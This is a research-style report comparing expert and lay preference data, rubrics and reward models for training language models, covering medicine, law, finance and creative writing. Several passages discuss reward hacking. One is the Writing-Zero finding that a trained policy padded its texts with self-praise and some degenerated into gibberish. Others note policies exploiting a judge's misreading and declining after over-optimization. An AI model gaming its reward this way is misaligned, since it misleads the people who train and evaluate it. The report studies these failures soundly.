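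Petrova and colleagues found that raters declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy in most everyday chats. But a rater who can't check an answer also has little choice except to call it a tie, and the overall vote then depends on everything else. The project included no experts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

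### Deciding whom to ask

Lay preferences are the better data when the developer wants to improve lay readers' reactions. A publisher of popular fiction has more use for the preferences of the 516 general readers than for those of the 28 writers. A company that makes a general chatbot needs to know how its users like to be spoken to, and should recruit raters who resemble those users, especially in age. For the supplier letter, the client needs the cooperation of a manager at the supplier, who may judge the letter's tone better than a lawyer would.

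Experts are worth their cost where lay readers would be harmed by errors they can't detect. For example, physicians could first reject any answer with a clinical error, and patients could then choose the clearest of the remaining answers. This keeps patients from rewarding a confident mistake and physicians from imposing a style that patients find hard to follow.

The two groups' choices should stay labeled by source, because a single reward model trained on both would average them in proportion to their numbers. In the prompted condition of the fiction study, 19 general readers and 3 experts judged each pair. Pooling their votes on quality would give the AI excerpts about 53% of the total, although the experts chose them only 27% of the time. Lay judgments are cheaper and usually more numerous, so they would tend to outweigh expert judgments in a mixed dataset.

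## Large collections of expert judgments: how far experts agree and what their preferences miss

If two lawyers disagree about which of two letters is better, a reward model can't match both of them. Disagreement among experts therefore limits how well any model can predict their choices, so a developer should know how much to expect before paying for thousands of labels.

The broadest measurement is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), for which professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism, wrote tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other people from the same occupation compared a model's finished work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. They could see the request and any reference files, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The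 blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognizable style and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

### The ceiling on predicting an expert

Suppose one answer in each pair is truly stronger, and every expert independently picks it with the same probability p. Two experts agree if both pick it or both miss it, so

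p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives p ≈ 0.82. A reward model that always identified the stronger answer would then match a single expert's label only 82% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the automated grader. If it picks the stronger answer with probability q, it agrees with an expert at a rate of qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). Setting this to 0.66 gives a q of about 0.75, so the grader is further behind the experts than the five-point difference in agreement suggests.

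Real pairs aren't all equally hard, which lowers the ceiling. At the other extreme, experts might be unanimous on 42% of pairs and split evenly on the other 58%. They would still agree 71% of the time (42% plus half of 58%), but even the best possible predictor would have to guess on the split pairs, so it would match a single expert only 71% of the time. Every mixture of these two extremes gives a ceiling from 71% to 82%. These figures are approximate, because Patwardhan and colleagues allowed ties and counted a tie against a firm preference as half an agreement.

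A reward model that predicts 75% of such labels may therefore have little left to learn from them. If one predicted 95%, the most likely explanation would be that the test pairs were unusually easy.

The ceiling applies to predicting one expert's label. More labels per pair can raise it, but how much depends on why experts disagree. If they disagree because of independent mistakes, and each is right 82% of the time, a majority of three is right about 91% of the time. If they disagree because the profession is evenly split on some pairs, a third opinion only breaks the tie at random. Developers can find out which applies by having five or ten experts label a small sample of pairs.

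Agreement also depends on who wrote the answers. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. In JudgmentBench, lawyers compared documents written by a single model and agreed 55% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 55% and 66%. A developer who trains on fresh comparisons also has experts compare two answers from the same policy, so this lower range is probably more realistic.

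### Physicians disagree about rubrics too

A rubric might reduce disagreement, because it replaces one broad question with many narrow ones. The best data on this come from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. A criterion might require the answer to include a particular fact or avoid technical jargon, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks whether an answer meets it.

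To test that automated grader, OpenAI had physicians check some answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In each case, a physician judged whether one answer met one criterion. Nearly every case was judged by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

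The physicians' 77.5% agreement is higher than GDPval's 71%, but it is also easier to reach by chance. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians who did so at random would disagree in about 35% of cases. The actual disagreement was 22.5%, about a third less. In GDPval, random choices would produce about 50% disagreement, and the actual figure was 29%, about two fifths less. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the rubric gave no obvious advantage.

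Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in the physicians' judgments into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician (some are stricter overall) | 2.4% |
| The criterion (some are harder to meet) | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

They attribute the last part to the individual case and treat it mostly as noise. But their statistical model has no separate term for the quality of an answer, so the 81.8% must also include differences between answers that both physicians noticed. The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. The variance of two judgments on the same case is, on average, half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. So disagreement over the same answer and criterion makes up about 60% of the total variance, and differences between answers that physicians agreed about make up the other 20 or so points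 of the 81.8%.

Very little predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. The choice of criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly. A model that used the length and wording of the texts predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance.

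A separate group of physicians had labeled some prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The disagreement rate was 28.0% for prompts that lacked context or were ambiguously worded, 13.4% for prompts where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. Physicians can evidently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, but they have more trouble when missing details leave each of them to imagine a different patient. A developer can easily fix this by adding details such as the patient's age or medication to the prompt, although these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

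Results from China support the same conclusion. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 matched rubric decisions about Chinese medical answers. Their agreement averaged 0.77 on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally and would be 1 if they always agreed.

### Noise or a real difference of opinion

A physician may overlook a dose on one reading and catch it on the next. Two physicians may disagree because they want different things from an answer. Averaging their judgments helps in the first case, but in the second it hides a decision about whose standard to follow.

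In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found a clear example of conflicting standards. After practising together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists rated 360 model answers to invented mental health prompts on eight five-point scales. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the scale. A value of 1 would mean that all the variation in ratings came from differences between answers, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention deficit disorder.

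Reliability was lowest for ratings of how clearly the model stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this scale, including almost all of those that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, she explained that she gave high marks only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Her colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. Both positions are reasonable, but the average of their scores, about 3, reflects neither.

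These figures probably overstate how often the three would disagree in pairwise choices. The reliability statistic counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, but a psychiatrist who scores every answer one point lower still ranks them in the same order. A rubric could also easily capture part of the dispute, with one criterion for an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI and another for a referral. All three psychiatrists would probably agree on whether an answer met each criterion, but someone would still have to decide how many points each is worth.

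In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected spreadsheets in which professional financial analysts had independently valued the same companies. The researchers scored one analyst's figures against another's, allowing margins such as 5% on forecast revenue and 10% on the share price. The median score was 0.33 out of 1. The analysts matched on the risk-free interest rate, which they can look up, in 66% of comparisons, but on the overall discount rate, which takes more judgment, in only 13%. A rubric written from one analyst's solution would therefore fail many competent analysts.

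Some valuations are better than others, even with differences this large. Lu and colleagues built a test that checks the arithmetic exactly but accepts any assumption within the range that professionals use. Senior analysts averaged 88 points on it, junior analysts 66 and finance students 43.

Ordinary preference datasets contain the same mixture of error and taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two general-purpose datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. In samples of disputed pairs, differing preferences about length contributed to about 40% of the disagreements, while errors in an answer contributed to 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. Standard reward models trained on these datasets favoured one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. The annotators weren't specialists judging work in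 their own field, so the proportions may differ for experts.

The direct way to separate noise from a difference of opinion is to show experts the same pair again some weeks later, since those with a stable opinion will repeat their choice. Neither the HealthBench physicians nor the three psychiatrists judged anything twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time for one borderline type of breast biopsy. If that is typical of close cases, a good deal of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from individual experts contradicting themselves.

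### What pooling does to disagreement

Most developers train a single reward model on everyone's choices, which amounts to holding a vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the Bradley-Terry model combines annotators' preferences by Borda count when the differences between them are hidden. This is the same voting rule that can pick the wrong strategy across prompts. When experts disagree, an answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen expert prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

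Suppose 100 psychiatrists compare three replies to someone who hints at suicidal thoughts. One reply sends the person straight to a crisis line, another only keeps the conversation going, and a third does some of both. Fifty-five psychiatrists rank the crisis line reply first and the mixed reply second. The other 45 rank the mixed reply first, the conversational reply second, and the crisis line reply last because they think it will make the person close the chat.

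| Reply | Borda score | Head-to-head majorities won |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | 55% | 2 |
| Mixed | 72.5% | 1 |
| Conversation only | 22.5% | 0 |

A reward model trained on all the individual choices would rank the mixed reply first, because nobody puts it last. If the developer first reduced each pair to its majority verdict, the crisis line reply would come first, because 55 psychiatrists prefer it to either alternative. This apparent data cleaning can therefore change which reply the policy learns to give. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many developers take the majority verdict first, and that this replaces the Borda count with a different voting rule, Copeland's.

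The outcome also depends on which replies the policy writes. If it stopped producing the conversational reply, the mixed reply would lose its easy wins against it, and the crisis line reply would rank first under both rules. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem, in which adding slightly reworded versions of one answer can change the rewards of unrelated answers.

Compromise has some merit in this example because everyone finds the mixed reply acceptable. But the Borda count can favor bland answers over distinctive ones that some experts love and others hate, which would matter more to a publisher than to a hospital.

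Majority voting can also hide a mistake that only one expert notices. If one of three physicians notices a dangerous drug interaction, the other two outvote the only correct judgment. A developer should send such a pair back for discussion, since the other two would presumably want to know about the interaction. Developers shouldn't force a consensus about values, though. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion can settle disagreements like the one between their psychiatrists, because one of them would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy.

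Developers need to record who made each choice so they can tell these situations apart later. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent group from one divided into two camps with strong, opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the camps. A reward model that is given each expert's identity can also exceed the ceiling of 71% to 82%, provided the experts differ in consistent ways. The developer must then decide which experts to follow. A crisis hotline could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach fits its work, but with a general chatbot it is often unclear what kind of help the next user needs.

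### Clinicians' preferences and clinical safety

Even if experts agreed perfectly, the answers they preferred might not be safe. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferred answers were safe, using data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate language models' medical answers. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 blind pairwise choices between answers from 13 models. They also rated answers on a rubric from −2 to +2. The researchers counted a rating of −1 or −2 as a clinically meaningful failure, which meant the answer could mislead someone or cause harm.

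They list the following results for 12 of the models, ordered by a Bradley-Terry score computed from the choices:

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
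| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

GPT-OSS, the most preferred model, had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, at 18.0%. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize the gap between this rate and the 7.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two models were almost tied on preference. Their scores differed by 0.09, which means that clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS about 52% of the time. The contrast with Llama 3.3 70B is more striking. Its rate of harmlessness failures was less than half that of GPT-OSS, yet by these scores clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over it 79% of the time.

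Across the models in the table, preference is almost unrelated to safety. The rank correlation between preference and failure rate is below 0.1 for both harmlessness and accuracy. A figure in the paper gives a much stronger correlation of −0.64 for harmlessness, but that value can't be reproduced from the listed failure rates.

The models didn't answer the same prompts, a serious weakness in the comparison that Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians tested only some of the models on images of heart tracings, where 87% of all answers failed on accuracy. A preference score partly corrects for hard prompts, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but a failure rate doesn't. A model that received all the hardest cases could win most of its comparisons and still fail often, even if every clinician always chose the safer answer. So differences between prompts could produce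 much of the mismatch in the table.

Stronger evidence comes from 5,168 pairs for which the clinician who made the choice had also rated both answers. The next table compares the ratings of the chosen and rejected answers.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equally | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
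| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that on each criterion, 39% to 46% of choices favored an answer rated no better than the other. In 19.8% of pairs, the chosen answer had no advantage on any criterion. But most of these cases are ties, and if two answers are equally safe, a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer one. When clinicians rated one answer as more harmless, they chose it 93% of the time, and when they rated one as more accurate, they chose it 97% of the time. The same person supplied the choice and the ratings, so some may have adjusted one to fit the other. Even so, the title's claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety is too strong for individual choices.

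The researchers also measured how well different features predicted the choices. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing, ratings for accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness together reached 0.59, and all the features combined reached 0.73, so most of the predictive power of the two groups overlaps. Elhassan and colleagues call the second group "surface" features, but completeness probably doesn't belong there, because leaving out a warning sign can be a medical error. Whether an answer refused to help or referred the user elsewhere made practically no difference.

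Clinicians tended to choose longer answers, as the lawyers in JudgmentBench did. Rubric scores can also favor longer answers. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 questions from clinicians, reports a score adjusted for length.

To correct the ranking, Elhassan and colleagues reversed every choice in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then fitted the Bradley-Terry model again. Several of the more cautious models moved up. They warn against reading the result as a definitive safety ranking, since the models still faced different prompts. The method also changes only contradictory choices, which were at most about 6% of the rated pairs, and it still counts one answer as the winner when both are dangerous.

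### How sound choices can favor a less safe model

Clinicians can prefer the safer answer nearly every time and still rank the less safe model first. Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts. The first gives dangerous answers to 18 prompts and the second to 7 different ones, and clinicians reject every dangerous answer. On the other 75 prompts both answers are safe, and clinicians prefer the first model's clearer writing 50 times. The first model wins 57 comparisons and loses 43, although it is dangerous more than twice as often. Each choice is sensible, but the total gives clearer writing the same weight as avoiding a dangerous answer, as Whitfill and Slocum's theory predicts.

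This problem affects a reward model less than a leaderboard, because a reward model scores individual answers and can learn from the 25 lopsided pairs in which the dangerous answer lost. Pairs in which both answers are dangerous are harder for it to learn from, because its rewards have no fixed zero point. Elhassan and colleagues don't report the number of such pairs, which would be the most useful figure for anyone planning to train on such data.

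In a follow-up in GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks where it had lost to a human professional's. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work could cause serious harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis. In about 26%, the expert judged the work unfit for use. In nearly half, the work was usable but weaker than the human's, and in 23% the new expert thought it was better. A pairwise dataset would record all of these as the same loss. The researchers didn't check the winning work in the same way, so some of it may also have been unfit for use.

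Rubrics don't automatically solve this problem, because a total score can also hide a serious fault. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, scored models on questions from business school cases. The best model earned 88.4% of the available credit but met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. Some of the missing points were surely trivial, but an average can't show which ones.

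Lu and colleagues deal with this by adding "gates". Certain faults, such as a balance sheet that doesn't balance, cap the whole score however good the rest is. One spreadsheet passed 96% of its checks, but its balance sheet was wrong in all five forecast years. Ordinary averaging would have given it 60 points, but the gate limited it to 40.

Pairwise data can also include a pass/fail test. After choosing between two texts, the expert says whether a professional could use each one as it stands. This takes very little extra time for someone who has just spent an hour comparing them. It would also give the developer a fixed standard, which choices alone don't provide, so a reward model could learn to score every unusable answer below every usable one.

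## Training experiments: rewards learned from preferences and rewards built from rubrics

Pairwise choice beat rubrics at ranking legal documents in JudgmentBench, but that doesn't show which kind of data is better for training. A reward model that predicts experts' choices well might still train a bad model. The direct test would be to train matched models, some on choices and others on rubrics from the same experts. Neither the rubric experiments from Scale AI and Surge AI nor the writing experiments from Alibaba and Tencent do this.

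Most of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 16, and GRPO converts each answer's reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so if a policy writes only two answers to a prompt, their advantages are the same size whether the rubric gives them 0.90 and 0.76 or 1.0 and 0.1. Whitfill and Slocum showed that choices can't reveal how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a gain on another. A rubric could in principle supply that information, but standard GRPO discards most of it.

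### What rubric rewards improved

Three studies trained models using rubrics or checklists. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics that language models wrote for medicine and science. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, had a model extract a checklist from each instruction, then used models and small programs to check responses against it. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, used rubrics written by human experts for following complicated instructions and for agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps.

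| Study | Base model | Reward | Baseline | Gain | Preference baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | Model-written rubrics | Same judge giving a mark out of 10 | Up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench | None |
| Gunjal and colleagues, science | Qwen2.5-7B | Model-written rubrics | Same judge giving a mark out of 10 | Up to 7% (relative) on GPQA-Diamond | None |
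| Viswanathan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Model-written checklists | The starting model | 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench, 3 on Arena-Hard | Existing general-purpose reward models, without expert choices for these tasks |
| Mehta and colleagues, instructions | Qwen3-4B | Expert-written rubrics | The starting model | 15.5 points on held-out prompts | None |
| Mehta and colleagues, agent tasks | GLM 4.6 | Expert-written rubrics | The starting model | 11.4 points on held-out tasks | None |

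Only Viswanathan and colleagues compared their method with preference-based rewards. Of the methods they tested, only theirs improved the model on all five benchmarks. But they used publicly available reward models, so their results don't show that checklists are better than a reward model trained on new choices by experts in the task's field. One of the benchmarks, InFoBench, also breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions, much as a checklist does.

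The same concern applies to Gunjal and colleagues' medical result, because HealthBench scores answers with rubrics. Their science result is smaller but more convincing, because GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions. The 31% medical gain is also measured against a weak baseline. When the judge could see a reference answer before giving its mark out of 10, the rubrics had only a small advantage.

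A second experiment by Gunjal and colleagues is more useful for deciding what to ask of experts. They trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had written rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark out of 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
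| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model derived from good answers, even though physicians' criteria also determined the test scores. In medicine, then, one approved answer per prompt may be about as useful to a developer as a rubric that an expert writes from scratch. Weighting the criteria also made little difference. In a separate comparison with model-written rubrics, the score was 38.8% when all criteria counted equally and 37.2% when they were weighted. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

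Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells expert data, and they argue that expert authorship is worth paying for. They cite a measurement in which human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones. Their experiments can't test this argument because they included no comparison model trained on cheaper rubrics. The experiments do show that a small amount of expert work can improve a model substantially. After training on about 900 prompts, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria on held-out prompts, almost the same as a model about 60 times its size that hadn't had this training. It also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two tests from other organizations. The largest gain on any part of those tests, 22.1 points, was in remembering instructions through a conversation, although every training prompt had a single turn.

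These figures come from one training run, so another run might give somewhat different gains. GLM 4.6, a much larger model, trained on customer support in a simulated company. It then improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three tool-use tests it hadn't trained for.

The experts also tested the model judge. After drafting a criterion, the expert graded an answer by hand and checked that the judge gave the same verdict. The expert then edited the answer to change the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One judge marked a poem as breaking a ban on alliteration because it contained "his heart", so the expert rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants. A misreading like this lowers the score by a few points in an evaluation, but in training the policy may learn to exploit it.

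### Errors among the best answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues worked out which mistakes in a reward do the most damage. They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting policy's answers, so a quality of 0.9 means that it beats 90% of them. The reward covers the same range from 0 to 1 but may put some answers in the wrong order. If f turns true quality into reward, the average true quality after training is

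∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β · (exp(1/β) − 1))

Here u is a reward, f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the answer that receives it, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy reweights its original answers by the factor exp(u/β). At β = 0.1, an answer with the highest reward gets about 150 times the weight of one with a middle reward.

The formula gives very different results for two reward models that make the same number of mistakes:

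| Reward at β = 0.1 | Average win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Every answer in the right order | 90% |
| Worse half in reverse order | 89.8% |
| Better half in reverse order | 60% |

The policy moves equally far from its starting point in all three cases. Reversing the worse half does almost no harm, because the trained policy almost never writes those answers. The result is idealized, since training rarely reaches the optimum and real reward models make errors that depend on more than quality. But it explains why a reward model's overall accuracy can mislead. If a developer pays lawyers to sort competent letters from hopeless ones, those labels will soon stop being useful for training the policy.

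A weakness of rubrics is that they often give good answers the same score. One of Zhang and colleagues' medical prompts describes a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and two strong answers each scored 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. GPT-4.1 compared them and revised the rubric. Among other changes, it added a criterion that the answer call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did. The new scores were 25 and 22 out of 27. The method repeats this step, each time comparing the two answers that score highest on the current rubric.

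Refinement on four varied pairs of strong answers helped most on pairs of stronger answers, as the theory predicts. Agreement with GPT-4.1's choices rose from 40.3% to 47.9% on those pairs, and from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs of weaker answers. The figures for stronger answers are below 50% because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors.

They also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's pairwise choices, which makes this the closest of these studies to a matched comparison. GPT-4.1 supplied the choices, wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers. In each case, the policy was Qwen3-8B-Base and its opponent was Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

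| Reward, in the health experiment | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, pairs from the starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both kinds of pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Original rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined on one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubrics refined on four varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

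Training with the original rubrics led to fewer wins than training with the reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers, and training with the fully refined rubrics led to more. So the result depends at least as much on rubric quality as on the choice between rubrics and preferences.

Several differences favored the refined rubrics. They drew on answers from 16 leading models, whereas the reward models were trained on pairs from at most two. GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics during training, while the reward model was a much smaller Llama model. The reward model also received no fresh comparisons as the policy changed, although that is the standard remedy for reward hacking. Finally, a model spelling out its own preferences is little evidence of whether a lawyer could do the same.

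Rubrics don't prevent over-optimization either. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse quickly. Those trained on fully refined rubrics kept their gains much longer but also declined late in training.

### Preference rewards for creative writing

Creative writing should suit preferences best, since few people can say in advance what a good story must contain. It also offers many opportunities for reward hacking. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of reward model at Alibaba, mostly on Chinese text. Both learned from a collection of about 200,000 pairwise preferences, though the paper doesn't describe the people who made them.

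The first was a scalar reward model, which assigns a number to a single text. The second was a pairwise model, which takes two texts, generates the principles that matter for that prompt, critiques both texts and then scores each from 0 to 10. During training, the algorithm picks one of the policy's own texts at random as a reference. Each of the other texts gets +1 if the pairwise model scores it higher than the reference and −1 otherwise. Because the reference comes from the current policy, the standard rises as the policy improves.

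| | Scalar reward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on creative writing preferences | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy on everyday writing preferences | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Trained policy, in-house writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Trained policy, WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |

The policy here was Qwen3-32B-Base, which scored 1.23 on the in-house test before training. The scalar model predicted people's choices better, partly because it had far more training data, but the policy trained with it scored lower on the in-house test than the other trained policy, and some of its texts had degenerated into gibberish. That policy still scored higher on WritingBench, a public test, so a developer who relied on WritingBench would have picked the wrong model.

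The scalar-trained policy also produced more self-praise. Explanations of how well its texts met the request made up about 22% of their length, compared with 4% for the other policy, and its texts were about 45% longer. Someone comparing two texts might well have a mild preference for one with a short explanation of this kind, but training amplified that preference until the policy added such explanations habitually.

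The two runs differed in their reinforcement learning algorithms as well as their rewards, so the result doesn't establish that pairwise rewards resist hacking better. The advantage was much smaller when training began from a model that had already learned to write from examples. People compared 166 texts by the two resulting policies and rated the pairwise-trained one better in 28 cases, the same in 120 and worse in 18. This difference could easily be due to chance.

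Another weakness of preferences is that they can favor a beautiful text that ignores the instructions. To address this, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, combined the outputs of two models into a hybrid reward. The first was a reward model trained at Tencent on 200,000 human-labeled pairs. The second turned each prompt's requirements into a checklist and tested whether a text met all of them.

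Simply averaging the two rewards doesn't guarantee that a violation hurts. Liao and colleagues instead subtract a penalty δ from every text that breaks a requirement, and make it just large enough to push all such texts below the group average:

δ = (n · r_max + n · γ − sum of all rewards) / (n − k)

The group has n texts, of which k break a requirement. The highest reward among those k texts is r_max, and γ is the minimum distance their rewards must be below the group's average after the penalty. Suppose the policy writes three supplier letters with rewards of 9, 8 and 2, and the second breaks a requirement by giving the supplier 10 days to fix the problem instead of 30. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The second letter's reward falls from 8 to 4, one point below the new average of 5, so training makes that letter less likely despite its good prose.

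Their results with Qwen2.5-32B show what each reward neglects:

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Preferences only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| Preferences with the variable penalty | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

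The first two tests measure writing, and the last two measure how well a model follows instructions. Training on preferences alone improved the writing but made the model worse at following instructions, and training on requirements alone made the writing worse. WriteEval compares each text with the one that human experts picked as the best of six leading models' answers, so even 11.6% was a clear improvement for this model.

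Human raters who compared 200 texts supported the mixed reward less decisively. They preferred it to preferences alone in 45.5% of cases and to the simple average in 33.5%; the rest were ties or losses. The paper's abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure. Still, the automatic results held across four models of different sizes, with one small exception on ComplexBench. A law firm could similarly combine a program that checks deadlines with a reward model trained on lawyers' choices.

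### How well reward models recognize good writing

A preference reward can teach good writing only if the reward model scores better writing higher. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, excluding texts with factual errors, serious grammatical errors or obvious departures from the prompt. A professional service recruited eleven annotators for their experience in judging creative work. They trained for eight hours and scored texts from 0 to 3. A pair entered the test if at least two of three annotators favored the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

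Four standard reward models picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average. The best reward models score about 95% on RewardBench, an older test of safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. This gap of about 42 points compares the best results on one test with an average on another, and one of the four models was built for mathematics. But the gap is similar within a single model family. Jia and colleagues list Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model at 94.3% on RewardBench, and Ying and colleagues measured 51.2% for a version of it on Chinese writing. That version's English results are identical to the mathematics model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so the exact four-model average is uncertain.

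Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging style requires a model to reason in words first. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker. They report 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning, but that is the best model's result in English, and the three such models average about 65% across both languages. General language models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it.

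Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) found in *LitBench* that reasoning could even make reward models less accurate. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum, counting the story with more upvotes as preferred. The best ones predicted readers' preferences on new pairs 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training. When they trained a model to explain its choice first, accuracy fell to 72%.

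So a reward model can learn literary preferences if it is trained on enough relevant examples. Careful selection mattered more than volume. Fein and colleagues removed pairs with nearly equal votes, adjusted for the extra time older stories had to collect votes, and balanced the lengths. Small reward models trained on much larger but less filtered sets, one of more than a million pairs, leveled off at 65% to 70%.

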